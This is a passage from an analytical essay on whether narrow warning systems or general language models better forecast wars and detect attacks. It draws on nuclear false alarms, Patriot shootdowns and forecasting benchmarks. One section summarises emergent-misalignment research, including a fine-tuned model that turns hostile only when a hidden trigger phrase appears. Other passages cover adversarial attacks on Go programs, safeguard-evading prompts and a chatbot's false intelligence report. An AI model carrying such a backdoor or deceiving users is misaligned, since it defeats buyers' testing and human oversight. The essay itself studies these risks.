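VIEWS, the system that produces a monthly risk map, has tested its methods more openly. In its first prediction competition, fifteen teams forecast changes in the number of deaths from fighting in Africa, two to seven months ahead. In a later one, teams had to give the chance of every possible number of deaths, which showed how uncertain they were. Lower is better on the main score. If nobody dies in a map square, a forecast of exactly 10 deaths scores 10, while one that gives equal chances to 0 and 10 scores 2.5 because it includes the correct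 number as a possibility.

This is a good way to compare forecasters, but the average can hide how well a model predicts new fighting, which is what a commander most wants to know. Most squares have no deaths in most months, and places with fighting this month tend to have it next month, so a model can score well by predicting that little will change. Forecasting the first deaths in a peaceful place is much harder, and closer to forecasting a surprise attack.

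The American military came closer to an operational warning system in Afghanistan, where Raven Sentry forecast insurgent attacks on towns. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) counts it among the clearest examples of AI's advantages. According to The Economist's account, which the paper cites, the system used weather, news, satellite images and records of earlier attacks. When it put the chance of an attack at 80 to 90 per cent, one followed about 70 per cent of the time, so it was somewhat overconfident. It was still about as good as human analysts and much faster. The Taliban attacked often and under similar conditions, so the model had plenty to learn from. The project ended with the American withdrawal in 2021.

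Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict where conflicts would break out. They blamed a shortage of good data and the difficulty of modelling individual decisions, such as a Tunisian fruit seller's decision to set himself on fire, which triggered the Arab Spring. AI has improved a great deal since then, but both obstacles remain.

### Rhombus Power and the invasion of Ukraine

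The most impressive claim for AI forecasting comes from Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company. *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024) reports that the company predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty, for an unnamed American agency. Rhombus says its software draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data, including news and satellite images.

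One correct forecast is weak evidence of skill. A company that gave an 80 per cent chance to every invasion people were worried about would also have been right about Ukraine. A buyer would need to see all of Rhombus's forecasts to judge the company, including those that failed, with proof of when it made each one.

The timing is also less remarkable than it sounds, because four months before the invasion, in late October 2021, Russian troops were already gathering near the border. In early November the CIA director flew to Moscow to warn against an attack. Rhombus may have helped American officials anticipate an attack, but there is no public evidence that it did. The case also does not clearly favour purpose-built systems, because Bajak describes the software as generative AI.

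### AI against skilled human forecasters

General models have a much better public record, though mostly on other questions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It uses questions whose answers are still unknown, so a model can't have seen the answers in training. Some questions come from prediction markets and others from databases, including ACLED, which records armed conflict around the world.

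In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The human baseline is also small. *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis of the benchmark, counts only 57 resolved questions from markets and 521 from databases for the superforecasters, and each set makes up half of the overall score.

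Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old baseline by having professionals and bots answer the same new questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of ten professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
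|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The two teams are now practically level, although the four best individuals last summer were all human. The progress has changed some sceptics' minds. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdraws an argument from the previous year that language models could not compete with the best people. (de Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company.)

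Most of the leading systems are language models combined with other software. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, discards what is old or irrelevant, and has several models make forecasts. Another language model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these specialised systems. The leading systems' success is good evidence for combining general models with other tools, but not for a narrow forecaster like VIEWS, which can't answer most of the questions.

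### Would that skill carry over to war?

A forecaster who predicts elections and oil prices well probably knows something useful about wars too. But we can learn little about predicting surprise attacks from the tournaments, because on most of their questions nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster. A government planning an attack will hide its preparations and may stage false ones. The evidence a commander most wants may also be secret.

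The Brier score, the usual rule for scoring forecasts, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 per cent for something that happens therefore scores 0.09, and lower scores are better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that superforecasters average about 0.039 on market questions, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system that spring.

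In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions about possible attacks, only one of which takes place, a forecaster who answers "zero" every time averages 0.001, which looks nearly perfect. A second forecaster who gives the real attack a 50 per cent chance and answers "zero" for the other 999 averages 0.00025, and would be far more useful. The difference between their scores is less than a twentieth of the gap between the superforecasters and the AI system.

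A fair comparison of language models with conflict-forecasting models would test both on the same places and dates, using the same information. ForecastBench's conflict questions are a start, but the institute's July announcement combines them with questions about finance and other subjects, and compares the AI systems with people, not with VIEWS.

*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026) claims that a language model built for military strategy was right about 73 per cent of yes-or-no geopolitical questions a year ahead, compared with 68 per cent for experts. The paper is too unreliable to be strong evidence. It gives the size of the training data as 2 billion tokens but says the model processed 2.048 trillion, which would mean training on the full dataset about a thousand times. It also calls any Brier score below 0.25 well calibrated, although a forecaster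 would score 0.25 by answering "50 per cent" to every question.

### What an alarm would mean

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, if attacks are rare enough. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the risk of a surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. A system checks for one every day, detects 99 per cent of attacks, and gives a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of days. Over 1,000 years:

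1. One attack is expected, and the system has a 99 per cent chance of catching it. That makes 0.99 true alarms on average.
2. There are 365,000 days, and a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of them makes 365 false alarms.
3. The share of alarms that are real is 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 365), or about 1 in 370.

An alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack only if false alarms were as rare as true ones. The system could then produce only about one false alarm every 1,000 years, instead of one every two or three years.

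Testing for this would take far too long, as it would for a Dead Hand. If a system gives one false alarm per 1,000 years on average, its chance of going *T* years without any is *e* raised to the power −*T*/1,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *T* is about 3,000. Engineers would therefore have to watch a system for about 3,000 years without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that it averages no more than one per 1,000 years.

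This arithmetic applies equally to a purpose-built system and a language model, because it depends only on how often attacks happen and how often the system is right. Inconsistency is an additional difficulty for language models. A false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent requires the right answer on 999 of every 1,000 days without an attack, but the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often gave different advice when asked the same question again.

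An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. On an ordinary day in this example, the chance of attack is 1 in 365,000. After an alarm, it is about 1 in 370, roughly a thousand times higher. That is enough to justify checking the radar or telephoning the other government, which take little effort, but nowhere near enough to justify launching missiles, because 369 out of 370 alarms would be false.

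A crisis raises the chance that an alarm is right, because an attack is more likely, but also produces more of the troop movements and threats that cause false alarms. If the risk of attack over the next month is 1 in 100, the daily risk is about 1 in 3,000, and an alarm is right about one time in four. If false alarms then became ten times as common, an alarm would be right only about one time in 31.

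A second, independent check helps much more. Suppose another system is equally accurate and makes errors independently of the first. Both would give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years, and nearly three in four joint alarms would be real attacks. This is why missile warning uses both satellites and radar, although in practice false alarms aren't always independent. Independent checks are much harder to get in forecasting, because two language models, or a language model and a narrow system, may rely on the same news reports, and one false report could mislead both.

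### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of war, unlike a forecast of rain, can affect whether the event happens. The computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasts that influence what they predict. Traffic forecasts do this when drivers avoid roads predicted to be busy.

A warning can prevent the attack it predicts. In spring 1973 Israel put its forces on alert because some of its leaders feared an Egyptian attack, and none came until October. If the alert made Egypt wait, the warning was right but looks like a false alarm. A model trained on such cases would learn to ignore the signs that had justified the warning. This would be hard to correct, because nobody knows what Egypt would have done without the alert.

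A warning can also make an attack more likely. A government that expects an attack may disperse its bombers and call up its reserves. Its rival may see this as preparation for war and do the same. During Able Archer, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US air forces in Europe, noticed that Soviet air forces were on higher alert but recommended against raising American readiness in response. PFIAB called this decision fortunate but ill-informed, because Perroots did not know how frightened some Soviet leaders might be.

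A made-up example shows why such a forecast is difficult to judge. Suppose the risk of war this year is 2 per cent if nobody predicts one, and that each percentage point in a government's forecast adds half a point to the real risk, because the government prepares for war and alarms its rival. A forecast of 2 per cent produces a risk of 3 per cent. The system's builders see that the forecast was too low and raise it to 3 per cent, which raises the risk to 3.5 per cent. If they keep correcting it, the forecast and the risk both settle at 4 per cent.

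At that point the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so its builders would see nothing to correct, even though it has doubled the risk. If each point in the forecast added a full point to the risk instead of half, the forecast and the risk would both keep rising towards 100%.

Not every forecast has this effect. American officials publicly predicted the invasion of Ukraine for months, and Russia still invaded. The danger is greatest when both sides can see each other's preparations but not the reasons for them, and each has something to gain by moving first. Nuclear rivals in a crisis can easily be in that position. A government could reduce the risk by responding to a forecast with steps that its rival can't mistake for an attack, such as sending submarines to safer waters well away from the rival's coast.

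RYAN's loop began even earlier, because the KGB's demands for information changed the reports it received before those reports could affect what the Americans did. Both problems affect narrow and general systems alike, but a general language model that advises thousands of officers could spread a mistaken forecast much further than a program in a single warning centre.

### What would settle the question

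For ordinary conflicts, researchers could find out fairly quickly which kind of system forecasts better. They would give the same questions to a narrow forecaster, a general language model, a language model joined to the narrow forecaster, and skilled people, and record all the answers before the outcomes were known. They would also test the simple rule that next month will resemble this one, and report results for new outbreaks separately from those for continuing wars.

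Tests of whether a language model can predict a war would have to use future events, because its training data may already cover past ones. If asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, the model could answer from memory.

Twenty new outbreaks would be enough for a first result. If a system warned of 15 of them, researchers could be reasonably confident that it catches more than half. They would have to count its false warnings too, because a system that always predicted war would catch every outbreak. The test could take forty years for wars between states, which have broken out about once every two years since 1816 by the standard academic count.

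Military build-ups offer a quicker test, because there are more of them and most don't lead to war. Each time a country massed troops near a border, forecasters could predict whether it would attack within 90 days. They could also make conditional forecasts, which Alexander lists among the next challenges for AI, such as how the chance of attack would change if the other side mobilised. These are especially useful to a commander but hard to score, because only one of the two possibilities happens.

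The researchers would have to keep the forecasts secret until afterwards to stop them from affecting events. Few people would be willing to do that if a trusted system gave a 90 per cent chance of a major war. As a compromise, the researchers could seal most forecasts but release the most serious warnings, and record who saw those warnings and what they did.

PFIAB's review criticised American analysts for settling on a single explanation of Soviet behaviour instead of listing the main alternatives, with the probability of each and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Researchers could also require such a list from every system, and then check whether it included the true explanation.

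A system that did badly in these tests should not be used to warn of a nuclear attack. Good results would show only that a system can forecast wars that resemble earlier ones, so its ability to predict a nuclear attack would still be untested.

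## Do purpose-built systems fail more safely?

Purpose-built warning and air-defence systems have been in service for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of their worst failures. Investigators could usually work out much of what had gone wrong, which is harder with a language model. But three nuclear false alarms ended harmlessly mainly because officers could check other sensors or knew things about the world that the software could not use. A Patriot missile crew in Kuwait in 2003 had much less information, and shot down a British aircraft.

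### A simulated attack in November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, American missile crews on the Great Plains received warning of a massive Soviet attack because a simulation of one had got into the computers NORAD used for live warning. The crews strapped themselves into their chairs and prepared to launch, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

NORAD was testing software on the same system that processed real warnings. In a letter that the National Security Archive has published, NORAD's commander reported that four months of investigation had failed to reproduce the exact fault, which could have been a human error, a computer error or both. The official inquiry was therefore less certain than the usual story, in which a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked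 Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the network's design spread the false data widely.

Officers discovered the mistake by checking the raw satellite data and contacting radar sites, none of which had detected an attack. Some people were sceptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. The software had processed its input correctly, but it had no political information that could have made an attack that morning seem unlikely.

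The warning system's narrow purpose helped with the repair. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes a separate test centre that NORAD set up for $16 million. Keeping tests off the live system should prevent this kind of alarm whether a person or a computer caused it, so engineers could guard against a repeat without finding the exact fault.

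### A faulty chip in June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In late May 1980 a chip in the equipment that prepared them began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s. The first false numbers appeared at two command posts on 28 May, but they lasted about six seconds and nobody sounded an alert.

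Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the much longer alarm on the night of 3 June from official records that sometimes conflict. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received the first false warning that night.

| Minutes after the first false warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 missiles from submarines, then 200 |
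| 2 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 6 | The same screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | A Pentagon screen shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 24 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |

Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in their Senate inquiry, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different numbers. NORAD's own screen showed no attack because its data came by another route, but NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

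In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers had changed the software after the 3 June alarm so that it would recognise a repeat of the error. On 6 June, NORAD was running the equipment as before to find the fault when the false missiles reappeared. The changed software did not catch the error immediately, and bomber crews started their engines again.

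GAO wrote that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Seven months earlier, Hart and Goldwater had said that the June alarms brought the country nowhere near nuclear war. The senators seem closer to the truth about these two nights, because senior people would have had to make several more decisions between starting the engines and launching an attack.

The system's narrowness made the error easier to check and explain. The number on the screen could be compared directly with the satellite and radar data, and investigators traced the fault to one type of chip. Podvig asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown an AI-written assessment instead. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment. A fluent summary might also have hidden the jumps from 2 to 200 to 2,020 that made the data look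 absurd.

### Sunlight on clouds in September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite monitoring bunker outside Moscow, judged the report a false alarm. The system had mistaken sunlight and clouds for missiles (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*).

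The designers had known sunlight could cause false alarms. Forden and colleagues explain that the satellites viewed American missile fields across the edge of the earth, so that a rocket's plume would appear against black space instead of bright clouds. This reduced false alarms but could not rule them out. A second group of satellites, viewing from a different position, later provided a check, since sunlight was unlikely to trigger false alarms in both groups at once.

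Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* reports that Petrov doubted the warning partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. But missiles from the United States would take many minutes to rise above the radars' horizon, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says that he decided in less than five minutes, largely on a guess, and that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

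His distrust was well founded. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but was unreliable for individual launches. A report of five missiles was therefore the kind it was least reliable for. An officer who knows about a limit like this can take it into account when judging a warning, and a narrow system's limits are easier to list than a language model's.

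Petrov doubted the warning mainly because of how a nuclear war would probably start, and the satellite software had no information about that. Programmers could have added a rule that treated any attack by fewer than ten missiles as suspicious, but an enemy who learned the rule could then have fired nine at the command centres. Petrov's reasoning had the same weakness, but a person can consider the circumstances and change their mind, whereas the rule would apply every time.

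### Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units fired in eleven engagements. Nine were against Iraqi missiles, and two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three people.

A battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado on its way back to base, killing both crew. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The British inquiry, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found a long chain of contributing causes, including these:

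1. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because it covered many types from around the world. The Tornado's flight path fitted it as the aircraft began to descend.
2. The Tornado's transponder, which answers a coded radio signal to identify an aircraft as friendly, had a fault that the crew didn't know about.
3. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
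4. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of nearby air traffic.
5. The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, but a US Army study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), puts it at less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

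In April, a Patriot system shot down an American F/A-18 that it had misidentified as a ballistic missile. Operators at two batteries and a command centre made the same mistake, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Agreement between several screens gives little protection against such errors if they all rely on similar software and data.

Narrowness did the most harm in the Tornado case. The battery's software checked height, speed, direction and the transponder signal, but not whether a plane was due back at the nearby base or which missiles Iraq had. The inquiry thought the software's definition of an enemy missile should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. That would have made the system even narrower and probably safer in this war, but it might have missed an unfamiliar missile in a later war.

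### When the situation changes

Patriot's crews and software were prepared for a different kind of war from the one they fought in Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that largely automatic operation made sense against heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 allied flights.

About 60 Patriot units were in the field, so if every unit tracked every flight, they had up to 2.5 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three mistakes. The classification software may therefore have been extremely accurate by ordinary standards and still unsafe with that much air traffic. This is distribution shift, and it affected Patriot's operators too. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports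 that, according to an Army briefing, 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened the operators' ability to keep track of other aircraft.

In January 1995, a Norwegian rocket launched to study the Northern Lights exposed the same kind of weakness in Russia's radars. Scientists had fired many rockets from the same island, but this one had an unusual combination of stages. Forden and colleagues calculate that its speed, altitude and discarded parts would have resembled those of an American Trident missile on radar. Russia has never released the details, but Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radar computers raised an alarm. The satellites could show that no missiles had left the American silos, which probably helped Russian leaders decide that there was no attack.

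A learned classifier can be confidently wrong about something new because it has a fixed list of answers. Suppose a program can answer only "missile" or "aircraft". It gives each a score, and a standard formula turns the gap between the scores into probabilities. A gap of three points in favour of "missile" becomes a 95 per cent chance of a missile, even if the object is a research rocket. Engineers can add an "unknown" category, but they have to decide how unusual an object must be to count as unknown. If they set the threshold too low, operators get too many unknowns to check, and if they set it too high, the program still labels the research rocket a missile.

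Messmer sees a similar problem for AI in nuclear warning. Almost all the available data come from peacetime, when armed forces behave differently than they would in a crisis.

### When an opponent looks for weaknesses

A system can also fail because somebody has studied it. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, a narrow system that plays far better than any person.

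The attacking program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned what made KataGo lose. It eventually won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. The attacker was not good at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it easily. It let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then gradually surrounded the ring KataGo had formed. KataGo did not respond to the danger until it was too late to save the ring.

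A strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. The attacking program won only a few per cent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs it had not trained against, but Pelrine could adapt the method to beat other programs. An enemy might therefore learn something useful about a secret military system by practising on a similar one.

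The obvious response is to train the system against the trick. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, then trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding examples of the trick to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Several rounds of training an attacker, then training the defender against it | 81% |
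| Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against the old attacks, but none held up against new ones. Most of the new attacks were still variations on surrounding a ring, so as of that study, researchers had no reliable defence even against a type of attack they already knew about.

It should be easy to build a secure system for Go, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A battle planner has none of these advantages. An enemy might find a pattern of decoys that makes the planner send its interceptors to the wrong place every time, and then save the trick for a real war. The method used to attack the Go program KataGo would require a copy of the planner or something close to it, so secrecy gives some protection.

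The Go results undermine the idea that a narrow system is secure because it has performed superbly in ordinary tests. They are not a reason to use a language model instead. People have repeatedly found prompts that get around language models' safeguards, and an enemy has many more ways to reach a model that reads foreign news and intercepted messages.

### When the objective leaves something out

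A planner can also work as designed and recommend a disastrous attack. Suppose it has to choose between striking first and waiting, and its builders have set the loss from striking first at 30 and the loss from being struck at 100. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting leads to an average loss of 100*p*, while striking leads to a loss of 30 whatever the enemy intended. The planner therefore recommends striking when it estimates the chance of attack at more than 30 per cent.

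Suppose the builders forget to count the civilians a first strike would kill and the allies it would lose, and so score its harm at 5 instead of 30. The planner will then strike whenever the forecast chance of attack is above 5 per cent. If a perfectly calibrated forecast puts that chance at 10 per cent, this planner will strike, while one using the score of 30 would wait. In nine out of ten such cases, it would be striking a country that was not going to attack.

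Both versions also assume that a first strike would prevent any retaliation. If there is a 50 per cent chance that surviving submarines would retaliate and do 60 points of damage, the average loss from striking rises from 30 to 60 points, and the threshold rises to 60 per cent.

Leaving out an option matters as much as leaving out a cost. Suppose the country could also disperse its forces, which costs 2 and halves the damage from an attack to 50. The average cost of dispersing is 2 + 50*p*. If a first strike still costs 30, the planner would wait when the risk of attack was below 4 per cent, disperse between 4 and 56 per cent, and strike above 56 per cent. Without the option to disperse, it would start a war at any risk above 30 per cent.

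Ordinary software tests would not reveal any of these mistakes, because the output matches the formula. Officials who read the formula could see the 5 and object to it, but they would be less likely to notice a harm that nobody had listed. People who disagree with the builders should therefore review the list.

### When a general model is retrained for one job

Retraining a general model for one task can change how it behaves on everything else, so retraining it on military material may not make it narrow.

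Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without warning the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none.

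The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security class, so the code itself was apparently not the cause. The model seems to have learned something broader from the examples in which the assistant deceived the user. Another version of the model behaved badly only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt, so a buyer who didn't know the phrase could have tested it thoroughly without finding the problem.

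Researchers later found the effect with other training material and in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and the models gave harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that retraining an affected model on a few hundred good examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

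All of these experiments used harmful examples, so they don't show that accurate data on radars and fuel consumption would make a model hostile. But Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even retraining on harmless material could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Military training material might also contain examples that reward deceiving an enemy or ignoring civilian deaths, and nobody can be sure how far a model would generalise from them.

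A retrained model therefore lacks much of the narrow system's advantage in testing. If a company trains one to schedule aircraft repairs but officers can also ask it about enemy intentions, the company has to check more than the repair schedules. Restricting the inputs and outputs would help. If the software around the model accepts only a list of aircraft and returns only dates, it can't return a hostile opinion, although the dates could still be wrong.

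### Can engineers fix the faults one by one?

Supporters of narrow systems can reply that engineers learned from each of these failures, and that a fault in a small system stays fixed. NORAD's changes after June 1980 give them some support. NORAD stopped sending its line checks in the format of an attack warning, so a faulty chip could no longer turn one into a false attack warning by changing a zero to a 2. It also added a screen that showed what it was transmitting, and told the Strategic Air Command that, under most conditions, it should compare NORAD's data with the sensors before alerting its crews.

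When a language model's output includes a missile brigade that doesn't exist, developers have no equally clean repair. They can retrain the model or connect it to a database, but they can't identify and replace the part that caused the error, and retraining may change other answers.

The first repair in June 1980 failed within three days. The line check that caused the trouble was meant to make the system more dependable, but Podvig points out that it created a new way to fail. GAO (1985) told Congress that false warnings had continued even after NORAD dealt with the problems behind the earlier ones. Hart and Goldwater had expected this, writing that there was "no guarantee" against further false warnings.

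Patriot is a harder case for the reply, because people knew about the faults before anyone died. Hawley reports that prewar tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that developers didn't fully correct the problem and operators' training didn't cover it. The transponder system had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. When the Army later tested new software meant to fix the problems of 2003, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent". Hawley blames inadequate training as well as the technology.

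Other systems have had similar accidents since. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

The reply is therefore convincing for faults that can be checked against a definite right answer, such as a wrong digit in a message that should contain zeros. It is much weaker for classifying unfamiliar objects, resisting an opponent and choosing what to value, because the possible faults in those tasks have no obvious limit. It also assumes that engineers will have the chance to learn from a failure. An air force can investigate the loss of a Tornado and change its procedures, but a country may not survive the first serious failure of an automatic nuclear system.

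On this evidence, a narrow system is a better choice for detecting launches and reporting them, provided that independent sensors check it. Narrowness is more of a handicap in judging what a launch means. In 1983, recognizing the false alarm required knowledge of how wars start, which the satellite software lacked. A language model would have been trained on accounts of Petrov and might well flag an attack of only five missiles as suspicious, but that could reflect his story more than an ability to recognize the next false alarm.

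### A test with faults that nobody has seen before

A fair test would give the same sensor data to a purpose-built warning system, a general language model, and a language model connected to the purpose-built system. It would replay real events, of which there are many. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Testers would mix in simulated attacks, so a system couldn't do well by dismissing every warning as false.

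A separate team would then introduce faults that the builders hadn't seen, such as a broken chip, a stray training exercise, an unusual research rocket or a deliberate deception. If one system reported 20 per cent of these faults as real attacks and another reported 10 per cent, testing each on about 200 faults would usually be enough to detect the difference. The testers should record how far each error spread, whether the output gave an officer any reason to doubt it, and how long engineers took to find the cause.

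The builders would then repair their systems, and the team would attack them again with new faults to test the claim that narrow faults stay fixed. If the purpose-built system failed less often each time, and its repairs caused few new problems, the claim would be right for that job. If new attackers kept succeeding as often as they did in Go, fixing faults one by one would not be enough to make the system safe.

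## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch some of the machine's mistakes, usually by looking at evidence that the machine didn't supply. Everyone in this debate except supporters of automatic retaliation relies on people to catch mistakes, whether the machine is a missile-warning program or a chatbot. But in experiments, many people follow wrong advice even when the correct information is in front of them. In 2026, American aircraft apparently took off because of a chatbot's error that no one had checked.

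### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence of events:

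1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its manifest, which lists the cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
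4. The report circulated within the military, which began planning to intercept the ship.
5. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and stopped.

All of this comes from anonymous sources in a CNN article, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes at length. Four sources described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions.

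Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Their letter, quoted in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), relies on public reports and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it doesn't confirm CNN's account. The senators also asked whether other serious failures have stayed secret. The answer may matter more than this one case, because the public is most likely to hear about errors that somebody caught. If troops had boarded a ship and found ambiguous machinery, the false report might have passed for a correct one.

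The near-boarding is fairly well supported for an anonymous story, but the claim that the incident nearly started a war is one person's opinion. It is also unclear whether the chatbot made up the nuclear components or misread a real document.

The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering the error, but CNN reports that other officials found it. Only the analyst knew how the report had been made, and it looked ordinary to everyone else. If CNN is right, the analyst either didn't check the chatbot's claim or checked it and missed the mistake.

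### Would a cargo classifier have done better?

American intelligence has made this kind of mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States was sure that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited at sea for weeks during the dispute, and an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. A purpose-built system could also make a false claim about cargo.

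Suppose a classifier reads each line of a manifest and returns the probability that the goods are for a nuclear programme. It reads only the manifest, so it couldn't invent a link between the cargo and intercepted messages, but it could easily flag innocent cargo, because some pumps, valves and metals have both civilian and nuclear uses. If one shipment in 100,000 carries nuclear parts, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false flags for every correct one.

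Anyone who used such a classifier for a month would see its false alarms and learn to treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, so they would be unlikely to send aircraft because of one. The chatbot's finding may have been just as likely to be wrong, but the people who received it had no similar experience to make them doubt it.

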